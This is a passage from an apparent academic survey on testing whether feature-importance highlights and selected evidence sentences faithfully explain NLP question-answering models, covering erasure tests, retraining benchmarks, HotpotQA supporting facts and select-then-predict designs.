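Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a different argument. For a given trained model, they say, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. Their concern is what determines the output for the altered text. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. "Deleting" a word means replacing it with a special mask token, so every explanation compares the model's output for a word with its output for a lone mask token. The training data contained no mask tokens, so this second output depends largely on the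 random numbers the network started with and on settings its designer chose. The resulting highlight therefore partly reflects chance, though people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

How a word is deleted also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from movie-review sentences and found that replacing them with all-zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with mask tokens. The all-zero embedding is also the usual baseline for integrated gradients on text.

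Their remedy is to train the model on damaged text as well. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of the words removed at random. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged inputs and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of deleting words. It also changed the comprehensiveness scores. Each cell below gives the score in percentage points, first for ordinary training and then for training with damaged copies.

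| Method | BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 16.8 → 12.2 | 15.5 → 11.8 |
| LIME | 52.0 → 36.3 | 39.8 → 28.6 |
| Random search | 55.8 → 31.6 | 35.3 → 22.2 |
| Parallel local search | 72.8 → 47.8 | 40.0 → 27.0 |

Every score is lower after the extra training, so part of the apparent importance of the highlighted words probably came from the model's erratic response to damaged text. On BoolQ, random search does better than LIME with ordinary training but worse with the extra training, although the margins of error overlap.

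The extra training lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets. It also requires access to the training process, which users of a commercial model don't have. The explanations then describe the new model, which may work differently from the one people wanted to understand. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may not remove all the influence of chance.

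The last two methods in the table search for highlights directly instead of scoring words. Random search tries up to about 1,000 random highlights and keeps the best-scoring one, while parallel local search starts from several random highlights and improves them by small changes. On sufficiency, random search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. So a method can score well just by searching for high scores, and it's doubtful that the resulting highlights explain more.

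On MultiRC, the highlights from parallel local search made the model about ten points more confident than the full passage did. Such a highlight must have left out text that lowered the model's confidence, and a reader would want to know about that text. Input reduction used a similar search to produce its one-word questions.

### Retraining without the important words

Hooker and colleagues proposed masking the highest-scoring words in every example, training a new model on what is left, and measuring its accuracy. If the scores are faithful, accuracy should fall further than it does after masking random words. The new model is trained on masked examples, so the masked test inputs resemble its training data.

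Repeated information can still make a faithful method look unfaithful. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful method might highlight only "great", and the retrained model would learn to use "liked" instead. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the scores after each round of retraining. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked", which is then masked in the next round.

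They summarise the result as the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the method's masking, as a percentage of the area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word masked. A score of zero means the method is no better than random. Suppose accuracy is 100% with nothing masked and 40% with everything masked. With half the words masked, it is 80% if the words are chosen at random and 50% if the method chooses them. The first area is 15 and the second is 35, so the method scores 43%.

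The procedure takes too much compute to be practical for large language models, since ten levels of masking with five training runs at each level come to fifty runs for each method and data set. It also can't evaluate an explanation of one particular model, because each run trains a new one. The scores instead describe how well a method tends to work for a type of network on a task.

Masks can also reveal the label. If a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains must be in a positive review, and the new model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

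*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses the same percentage but avoids the repeated training because its model is already trained to accept masks. On a simple question-answering task, leave-one-out scored 125%, integrated gradients 102% and the gradient 88%. A score above 100% means masking some of the words left the model less accurate, on average, than masking all of them. This can happen if the method removes the words that support the right answer and leaves those that support wrong ones. Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test for the same reason that LIME has one in *ERASER*.

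### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights require no extra computation, and for years researchers displayed them as explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that they were unreliable. According to Madsen and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found little correlation between attention weights and either gradients or leave-one-out. They also changed the weights by hand and found that very different weights could produce the same prediction.

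Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the gradient and leave-one-out might be the unfaithful ones. The methods also measure different things, so even two accurate methods can disagree, as leave-one-out and Shapley values did for the "how many" classifier.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the hand-made weights because the network might never produce them from real input. They trained second networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible, and found that they couldn't change the weights much without affecting performance. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues did a similar experiment and reported the opposite. Madsen and colleagues think that neither experiment measures faithfulness, because a network trained to have misleading attention is a different network from the one being explained.

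They applied their retraining test to the same networks and data sets that Jain and Wallace had used, including three question-answering tasks from the bAbI collection. In these tasks, short artificial stories describe people who move between rooms and pick things up, and the questions ask where someone or something is. Answering them requires one, two or three facts from the story. The test masks only words in the story. The table shows the results for an LSTM, an older type of network, with a single attention layer, and for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that has too many sets of attention weights to give one obvious score per word.

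| Task and network | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, LSTM | 66.5% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 59.1% |
| Two facts, LSTM | 75.4% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 34.6% |
| Three facts, LSTM | 77.7% | 73.0% | 53.9% | 25.9% |
| One fact, RoBERTa | | 64.2% | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| Two facts, RoBERTa | | 57.8% | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Three facts, RoBERTa | | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

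Attention does as well as the gradient here, and clearly better than integrated gradients when the question needs two or three facts. But on a set of movie-review sentences, integrated gradients scored 37.8% for the LSTM, while attention scored only 15.7%. The best method depends on the task and the network, so a claim that attention is or isn't an explanation is too general.

These figures seem to contradict *ERASER*, where attention barely beat random scores, but the networks and the tests were different. For MultiRC and CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues computed attention on top of BERT and an LSTM, where the representation of each word already contains information from the words around it. A high weight on "Paris" may therefore reflect the whole sentence, and deleting "Paris" would be a poor test of it. The retraining test also measures what new networks can still learn, whereas comprehensiveness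 measures how one trained network reacts.

The bAbI results have their own weaknesses. The LSTM answered only 68% of the two-fact questions and 60% of the three-fact questions correctly, and its accuracy varied a lot between training runs. The method scores also have wide margins of error. For example, the score of −27.9% for integrated gradients could be anywhere from about −77% to −10%.

### Tests with a known answer

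A highlight is easier to check when researchers already know what the model relies on, which they can arrange by planting a shortcut in the training data. For example, a researcher could add the made-up word "zorp" to some of the training questions and label all of those questions "number". A classifier trained on this data will probably learn to output "number" whenever a question contains "zorp". The researcher can confirm this by adding "zorp" to new questions, then check whether each highlighting method gives the word the highest score.

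In 2021, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in real data sets and, according to Madsen and colleagues, also found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. Madsen and colleagues consider planting shortcuts the most valid alternative to their own test, but they caution that a model may process an example with a planted shortcut quite differently from an ordinary one. A method that finds a planted word such as "zorp" can detect a crude clue, but an ordinary answer usually depends on how the question relates to the passage.

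Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, tried to get known correct highlights without planting anything. They used SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and had models predict only whether the passage contained an answer. When a model correctly predicts that it does, *QUACKIE* treats the sentence containing the answer as the correct highlight and checks how highly each method ranks it. Rychener and colleagues chose the whole sentence because the answer itself may not show that the question is answerable. For "What is the capital of France?", the words "capital of France is" suggest that an answer follows, but "Paris" alone is useless to a model that hasn't already learned the fact.

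Rychener and colleagues argue that a model has to use the answer sentence, because without it the passage no longer contains the answer and the correct output changes. But this only shows what a model *should* do, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging faithfulness by that. Rychener and colleagues anticipate the objection and point out that SQuAD's creators found one sentence was enough to answer 86.4% of the questions. They also report that the models' confidence in "yes" fell much more when they deleted the answer sentence than when they deleted the rest of the passage. A passage with one sentence missing still reads like normal text, so the altered-input problem is fairly mild here.

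This is decent evidence that the models usually relied on the answer sentence, but it doesn't show that they did for any particular question. About one question in seven needs more than one sentence. Some passages may state the answer twice, and a model might sometimes output yes just because the passage is on the right topic. In those cases, *QUACKIE* would penalise a method for describing the model accurately. Keeping only the passages where deleting the sentence changed the model's output would have removed most of these cases.

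### Predicting the effect of realistic edits

Someone who sees a word highlighted in a passage may reasonably assume that changing it could change the answer. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested this assumption in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, using edited passages that still read like normal text.

One question from Ye and colleagues depends on whether two films are both documentaries, and the model, a version of RoBERTa, correctly answered yes. Integrated gradients highlighted the word "documentary" for both films, as a person might expect. Ye and colleagues then replaced "documentary" with "romance" for each film alone and for both together. The model answered yes every time, so it wasn't comparing the genres. They admit that a romance about smoking is an unlikely film, but the edited text is far closer to what the model might be given than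 a passage with words removed.

They did this for 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. For each explanation method, they used only the original passage to score the words they were going to change, then added up the scores. If the total was above a threshold, they predicted that the answer would change. The accuracy of these predictions measures how much the explanation reveals about the model's behaviour.

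They also tested 50 "bridge" questions, which require finding one fact in order to look up another. One asks what goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted to be in 1992. They added a sentence saying that Robert Lewandowski was voted the World's Best Striker that year, which should fool a model that ignores whose father the question is about. They predicted that the model would be fooled if most of the question's total score was on its main clause. In a third test, they used 276 SQuAD questions with misleading sentences of the kind Jia and Liang had introduced, and predicted that the model would not be fooled if names and numbers in the question had high scores.

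| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no questions | Bridge questions | SQuAD with misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| The model's confidence | 64.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| DiffMask, which learns what to mask | 66.0% | 68.0% | 57.6% |
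| Archipelago (pairs of words) | 56.0% | 62.0% | 58.6% |
| Attention attribution (pairs of words) | 66.0% | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs of words) | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

The explanations contain real information, since most of them predict better than always guessing the more common outcome and better than the model's own confidence. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize its accuracy on these same questions. With 50 questions, the difference between 84% and 72% is six questions.

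The last three methods score pairs of words. Ye and colleagues argue that this suits question answering better, because a model has to match the question with the passage. A high score for "documentary" alone doesn't show whether the model compared the word with the question, compared it with the other "documentary", or reacted to the word by itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) makes the same point about fact-checking, where separate scores for "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence can't show that the model connected the two.

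Attention attribution scores the link between two words by applying the integrated-gradients procedure to attention weights. The original version scales the weights in all of the network's layers from zero to their actual values at the same time. But the weights in later layers depend on what happens in earlier ones, so Ye and colleagues scale one layer at a time:

$$\text{score}(A_i) = A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(D, \alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\, d\alpha$$

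Here $A_i$ is the table of attention weights in layer $i$, $D$ is the input, $F$ is the model's output when only that layer's weights are scaled by $\alpha$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

The results support this method more than they support pairs of words in general. Archipelago also scores pairs and did worst on both sets of HotpotQA questions, perhaps because it runs the model with nearly all of the text masked. On the yes/no questions, the original attention attribution did worse than LIME. To make a prediction, Ye and colleagues added up all the pair scores that involved the words of interest, which discards which words went together. The better predictions may therefore come from computing scores more accurately, and the value of showing readers the pairs remains untested.

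Some behaviour didn't show up in any of the explanations. Changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, and Ye and colleagues suspect that the model favoured answers in certain positions. A highlight can't reveal such a preference because no word in the passage is responsible for it.

### Testing the measures themselves

Most of the studies above use a measure to judge explanation methods. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, check two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, against a test in which they know where the answer came from. They give a language model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, such as one that puts the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage,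 and if it answers "Newport", they conclude that it used its memory. A good explanation should give the passage's words more weight when the answer is "Ankara".

Across five models and four data sets, integrated gradients and attention weights were nearly useless for telling whether the model had used the passage, although Sun and colleagues report that both had scored well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their five highest scores in the passage removed only about 9% of the uncertainty. Leave-one-out removed about 20%, but its results varied widely. When there were two long passages, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one, regardless of which the model had used.

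Standard measures are not enough to show that a highlight is faithful if they give high scores to methods that fail such a basic test. The evidence that they do is not entirely clear, however. In the experiments with two passages, Sun and colleagues found that the methods that did better also scored better on the standard measures, and they take this as a sign that the measures are related to usefulness. They also ran integrated gradients with only 10 steps, which is probably too few for an accurate result. The passage about Newport County also describes the club as based in Newport, so a model that answers "Newport" may have copied it from there. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

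Sun and colleagues' own method performed best overall. It finds the part of the network's attention that most favours the model's answer over the alternative, then shows which words that part attends to. Unlike the other methods, it needs both possible answers in advance, and a user with an ordinary question wouldn't have them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, so better experiments may not make them agree. One measure checks whether a method's scores add up to the change in the model's output. Any method that satisfies the completeness axiom, such as integrated gradients, passes this check automatically.

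Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Infidelity alters the input and compares the real change in output with the change that the word scores predict:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

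where $\phi$ is the list of scores, $I$ is the part of the input removed, $s$ is the model's confidence, and the average is over the removals that the researcher chooses to test. Lower is better.

That last choice can determine which method has the lower infidelity. For the "how many" classifier, leave-one-out gives the two words scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and their Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.45. Removing either word alone lowers confidence by exactly its leave-one-out score, so leave-one-out has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.0225. Removing both words together lowers confidence by 0.8. The Shapley values add up to 0.8, so their infidelity is zero, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.1 and have an infidelity of 0.09.

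Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices have to be based on the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, stating the principal reasons for the decision. They find that even this setting justifies only some of the choices behind one bank's procedure and leaves others open.

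People who use question-answering systems can need highlights for different purposes. A lawyer who plans to read only the highlighted part of a contract needs to know that this part is enough to support the answer, so sufficiency is the more relevant measure. An editor who wants to know whether correcting a date in an article would change the system's answer needs a test like that of Ye and colleagues, because deleting the date doesn't show what the model would do with a different one.

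## Do the evidence sentences that a model selects show how it reached its answer?

Methods such as LIME and integrated gradients highlight parts of the input after a model has answered. Some question-answering models instead select supporting sentences as they give the answer. Readers can check these sentences easily, and researchers can score them against human annotations. But a model can select the right sentences and still reach its answer another way. This is especially likely with multi-hop questions, which are meant to require combining several facts, because a model can often answer them from just one of those facts or from what it learned in training.

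### Supporting facts in HotpotQA

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents 112,779 questions for training and testing such models. Crowd workers read the opening paragraphs of two related Wikipedia articles, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. In the standard version of the task, a model receives the two paragraphs shuffled among eight other Wikipedia paragraphs that resemble the question.

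One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other names him as the singer of Malfunkshun. Five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs are supporting facts.

A model gets separate scores for its answer and its sentences, and a joint score that combines them. Precision is the share of the model's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the correct material that the model output. The joint score multiplies each across the two tasks:

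$$P = P_{\text{ans}}\,P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R = R_{\text{ans}}\,R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad \text{joint } F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a model correctly answers "Malfunkshun" and selects four sentences, three of which are among the five supporting facts. The answer has a precision and recall of 1. The sentences have a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5, so the joint F1 is 0.67. A stricter score gives credit only if the answer and the set of sentences both match exactly.

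Yang and colleagues' own model had an F1 of 59.0 for answers, 66.6 for sentences and 41.4 for both together. Under the stricter score, it got the answer right for 45.5% of the questions, the set of sentences right for 22.2%, and both right for 12.0%. So when the model selected exactly the right sentences, it answered correctly 54% of the time, only slightly more often than it did overall.

Even a perfect joint score would not show that the answer depended on the selected sentences. The model builds a shared representation of the question and all ten paragraphs. One part of the network then picks the answer, and another estimates how likely each sentence is to be a supporting fact. The part that picks the answer can use any sentence, whether or not the other part selects it. Both parts learn from human annotations, so each can match its annotations without relying on the other.

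Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, read the outputs of this model and an improved one and found that some answers came from sentences the model had not selected, and that some selected sentences had nothing to do with the answer. To measure the problem, they deleted up to four of the improved model's selected sentences, which changed 77% of its answers. Deleting up to four unselected sentences changed 16%.

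The selected sentences clearly affected that model's answers, but this test can't show whether the model combined them. Most HotpotQA answers are phrases copied from a paragraph, so deleting the sentence that contains the answer will usually change the output, even if the model never used the other supporting facts.

### Answering without combining the facts

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that cannot combine information from different paragraphs. It uses BERT to process each of the ten paragraphs separately, finds a possible answer in each, and outputs the answer from the paragraph that seems most likely to contain one. Its F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published model at the time.

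One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The question's author meant readers to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that its former name was the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can answer from that paragraph alone and ignore the reserve.

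People can also answer many of these questions without seeing both supporting paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions. Students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4, and those who saw only the paragraph with the answer and the eight distractors had 82.1. The researchers also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27% needed both paragraphs. In 35%, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question. Another 26% contained conditions that a reader could ignore, 8% were ordinary one-step questions, and the rest had faulty annotations. Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph, and the single-paragraph model did little better than chance on those that required comparing facts from two paragraphs.

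Harder distractors helped less than one might expect. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that fooled their model, its F1 fell to 46.8, but retraining it on such distractors raised its F1 to 60.1.

Testing a model that cannot combine facts shows whether questions can be answered without combining them, but other models may still combine them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, therefore designed a probe that works on any model. It checks whether the model can still answer when it never sees the supporting facts together. They call answering this way disconnected reasoning.

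Their example question is which country became independent when the cold war started. The context includes the facts that the cold war started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. The probe runs the model on two versions of the context, each missing a different one of these facts. The confidences below are invented for illustration.

| Missing from the context | Model's answer | Confidence | Fact selected |
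|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the cold war | India | 0.8 | India's independence |
| India's independence | Ghana | 0.3 | The start of the cold war |
| Combined result | India | | Both |

The probe keeps the more confident answer and pools the selected facts. Here the combined result is entirely correct, although the model could not compare the two dates in either run. It could have found India just by looking for a country that became independent. If the model had given "Ghana" a confidence of 0.9, the combined answer would have been wrong, and the probe would have counted the model as needing both facts. A question counts against the model only if the model also answers it correctly with the full context. If a question has more than two supporting facts, the probe tries every way of splitting them into two groups and needs only one split to give a correct combined result.

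Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, a transformer language model, removing whole paragraphs instead of sentences. XLNet's answer F1 on HotpotQA was 71.9, of which 54.4 points remained under the probe. The other 17.5 points required seeing the facts together, about the same as for a much simpler and older network. On a score that requires both the right answer and the right paragraphs, XLNet beat the older network by 14 points, but only 3 of those points came from combining facts.

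For their probe, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on contexts with one supporting paragraph missing. It still identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of up to 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of up to 75.7. A model can therefore find most of the supporting facts one at a time, without combining them, so finding them is poor evidence that it combined them.

XLNet probably combined facts more often than the 17.5 points suggest. A model might connect two facts when it has both and guess when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently with part of the context than with all of it, and that the probe unfairly penalises a model that already knows the missing fact. The result also depends on the questions as much as on the model, so Min and colleagues' students would do badly under this probe too. They kept about 94% of the F1 without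 one of the paragraphs, but people who have both paragraphs may well use both.

Trivedi and colleagues also suggest a harder test, in which a model must classify its context as sufficient or insufficient for answering the question. Each question comes in three versions, two with a supporting paragraph missing and one with a distractor missing, and the model gets credit for its answer only if it classifies all three correctly. The test reduced the F1 that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

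### Current language models on multi-hop questions

Newer models can often answer correctly with one of the supporting facts missing. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max by deleting the annotated evidence for one step at a time. For each question that a model had answered correctly, they calculated the share of deletions that made the model fail, then averaged these shares. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of unrelated text. The table gives averages over the three models.

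| Questions | Deletions that mattered | Accuracy, full context | Unrelated text deleted | One step deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| HotpotQA with plausible distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

A model that used only the answer sentence and could not get the answer any other way would fail on one of the two deletions in a two-step question and score 50%. The HotpotQA figure is far lower. If each question has two pieces of evidence, at least two thirds of the correct answers stayed correct whichever piece was deleted. On a bridge question, the model could therefore still answer without the annotated sentence that gave the answer. It must have remembered the fact, found it elsewhere in the context or guessed. Memory is a likely explanation, since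 the questions are about Wikipedia articles and have been public for years. These models may sometimes need neither paragraph, whereas XLNet's shortcut still used one of the two.

Tao and colleagues then rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions to remove the alternatives. They replaced the people and works in each question with invented ones, so that the models could not rely on memory, and added complete chains of facts leading to wrong answers. One question, for example, is about a manuscript by a man's son, now in one museum, and the added text describes a manuscript by the man's nephew, now in another. On the rewritten questions, 94.4% of the deletions mattered, and the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the full versions correctly.

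So these models can combine facts when they have no other way to answer, and the low figures on the original questions are due more to the questions than to the models' abilities. This doesn't much help someone who wants an explanation, because most real questions are about real things, some of which the model already knows. For such a question, a correct list of supporting sentences may describe reasoning that the model didn't need to reach its answer.

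The deleted sentences are also the ones that annotators marked, which may not be the ones a model would select. A direct test would delete the evidence that the model itself selected, or change a fact in it, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

A model can also use a document without taking the intended reasoning step. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) examines two-hop questions that models answered correctly even though they could not name the bridge, the entity that connects the two documents. Erasing parts of the input showed that the first document still contributed to the answer. So listing both documents as evidence would be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to infer that the model identified the bridge from the first document and looked it up in the second.

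Some systems search several times for one question. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) points out that their designers commonly assume that finding the right documents at each step is enough for correct reasoning. A log of the retrieved documents shows only what the model could have used.

### Answering from the selected text alone

One remedy is to hide everything the model did not select. Schuff and colleagues changed the improved HotpotQA model so that it first selects sentences and then sets its internal representations of all the others to zero. The share of answers outside the selected sentences fell from 11.6% to 1.5%, but the answer F1 also fell, from 63.8 to 60.0.

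This doesn't fully separate the selected sentences from the rest. The network processes the whole context before it zeroes anything, and the layers that process it mix information between sentences, so the representation of a selected sentence may contain information from an unselected one. Deleting unselected sentences still changed 13.9% of the answers, compared with 16.4% before, but some of these changes may have occurred because the network selected different sentences after the deletion.

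A select-then-predict system avoids this leak by using two networks. A selector reads the whole input and passes on some of the text, and a predictor answers from that text alone:

$$h = m_s(x), \qquad \hat{y} = m_p(h \odot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h$ marks each word as kept or dropped, and $h \odot x$ is the text that remains. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) calls its version of this design, FRESH, "faithful by construction" because the predictor receives only the remaining text. FRESH selects that text using scores from attention weights or gradients, and trains the selector and the predictor separately. The scores don't have to be faithful themselves, since they are only used to choose the predictor's input.

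Selectors can learn in other ways too. The pipeline in *ERASER* trains its selector on human highlights. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) trains the selector and predictor together, with a penalty that keeps selections short. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) uses no human highlights. Its model attempts the task from each candidate piece of evidence separately and learns to give high scores to the pieces that work best. On three data sets, it performed competitively with an ordinary BERT model.

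In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2021) compare two select-then-predict systems with their own model, which reads the passage and outputs an answer and the numbers of its evidence sentences. Both tasks in the comparison have yes/no answers, because MultiRC systems judge whether a proposed answer is correct. Evidence F1 measures the overlap between the selected words and the human highlights.

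| System | Answers from | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ evidence F1 | MultiRC accuracy | MultiRC evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ERASER* pipeline | Selected text | 54.4% | 13.4 | 63.3% | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | Selected text | 63.4% | 19.2 | 66.4% | 54.0 |
| FiD-Ex | Passage | 76.9% | 59.7 | 79.8% | 72.0 |

Select-then-predict appears to lower accuracy in the table, but the systems also differ in other ways. BoolQ passages average about 3,400 tokens, and FiD-Ex can read much more of them than earlier models could. A simpler version of FiD-Ex that reads only one chunk of the passage and writes out its evidence in words scored 65.2% on BoolQ, less than two points above the information-bottleneck system. On MultiRC the simpler version scored 78.1%, about 12 points above the information-bottleneck system. Some of that gap may arise because FiD-Ex uses a different pre-trained network.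 *An Information Bottleneck Approach* also reports that, with human highlights for less than a quarter of the training data, its system closes the gap with models that read the full input on most of its tasks.

FiD-Ex has the best evidence scores in the table, but its evidence can't have produced its answers, because it generates the answer first. Asked whether Sanskrit is the first language of the world, it writes "False" and then the numbers of two sentences. Lakhotia and colleagues acknowledge this. They intend the sentences to help users check the answer, and therefore consider comprehensiveness and sufficiency inapplicable.

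### How a selector can settle the answer

The claim that select-then-predict systems are faithful by construction holds only for the predictor, because the selector reads the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that the selector can work out the answer itself and encode it in its choice of text. A selector for BoolQ, for example, could pass on one sentence when the answer is yes and two when it is no. The predictor would see only the selected text, but it could answer by counting the sentences, so a reader who studied their content would learn nothing about the decision. A sufficiency test would not detect this, because the predictor gives the same answer from the selected text by design.

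The two networks can develop a private code without anyone intending it, because training rewards right answers and such a code is one way to get them. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for these codes by training another network to predict a system's output from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where random guessing gives 50%, it was right 69% of the time for a system whose two parts were trained together and 54% for FRESH. On news topics, where random guessing gives 25%, the figures were 41% and 35%.

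The positions therefore carry some information about the output, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors use it. Selected words may fall in different places in positive and negative reviews even if the selector isn't using position to encode the answer. FRESH's lower figures make sense, because its selector isn't trained to help the predictor. But the predictor still learns from the text it receives from the selector, and it could pick up an accidental pattern.

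A selector can also determine the answer while passing on text that looks like a good reason for it. In a film review that Jacovi and Goldberg made up, the selector associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes on the word "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the result, but the highlighted text doesn't show this.

In multi-hop questions, a selector could do the same thing without any bias or code. If the question is where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born, the selector could connect the two documents itself and pass on only the sentence that gives Jørn Utzon's birthplace. The predictor would then copy the only city in that sentence. The selector would have done all of the difficult work, and the system would not explain how the selector chose the sentence.

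Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order so that the predictor first answers from the full input. A selector then chooses a highlight, and the predictor runs again on the highlight to check that it gives the same answer. This way the selector can't influence the original answer, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But the check is essentially a test of sufficiency, so it brings back the problem of judging a model by its response to fragments. It also can't show that the predictor relied on the highlighted text when it first answered.

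Some recent language models list their evidence before they answer. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes training a model to write a plan, a list of the documents it relies on, its reasoning and then its answer, with checks that these parts agree with one another and with the evidence. Because the list comes before the answer, it could influence the answer, which is impossible in FiD-Ex. But the model can still read every retrieved document while it writes, so it may use documents it left off the list. It may also have computed an answer before writing the list. Agreement between the parts can't rule out either possibility. Removing the unlisted documents and running the model again would at least show whether the listed ones were enough to produce the same answer.

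### QED and entailment trees

A list of sentences also leaves readers to work out how the evidence leads to the answer. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) makes the connection explicit by recording which phrases in the question and the passage refer to the same thing, and how the passage entails the answer. For the question about the theme song from *From Russia with Love*, such an explanation would select the sentence about the song and link "the theme song" in the question to the matching phrase in the sentence. The last step would be to check that the sentence entails that Matt Monro sang it. If a model answered "Lionel Bart", this check would reveal the error, whereas highlighting the sentence would not.

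Lamm and colleagues had experts annotate part of Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with explanations of the answers, and defined two tasks. In one, a system receives the answer and explains it, so the explanation can't be the source of the answer. In the other, the system produces both the answer and the explanation. Training on a fairly small number of these explanations seemed to improve the answers, which suggests that learning to produce explanations is useful, but doesn't show that a trained model gets any particular answer from the explanation it outputs.

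An entailment tree sets out a longer argument. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) presents EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees for school science questions. Its annotators received each question with the correct answer and some relevant facts, and arranged the facts into steps that a person would normally accept. The trees average 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. A tree for the question about moving a golf ball to the Moon might have these three steps:

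| Step | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight is the pull of gravity on an object. Gravity is weaker on the Moon than on Earth. | An object weighs less on the Moon than on Earth. |
| 2 | Someone moves a golf ball from Earth to the Moon. Moving an object does not change its mass. | The golf ball is on the Moon and has the same mass as before. |
| 3 | The conclusions of steps 1 and 2 | The move reduces the ball's weight but not its mass. |

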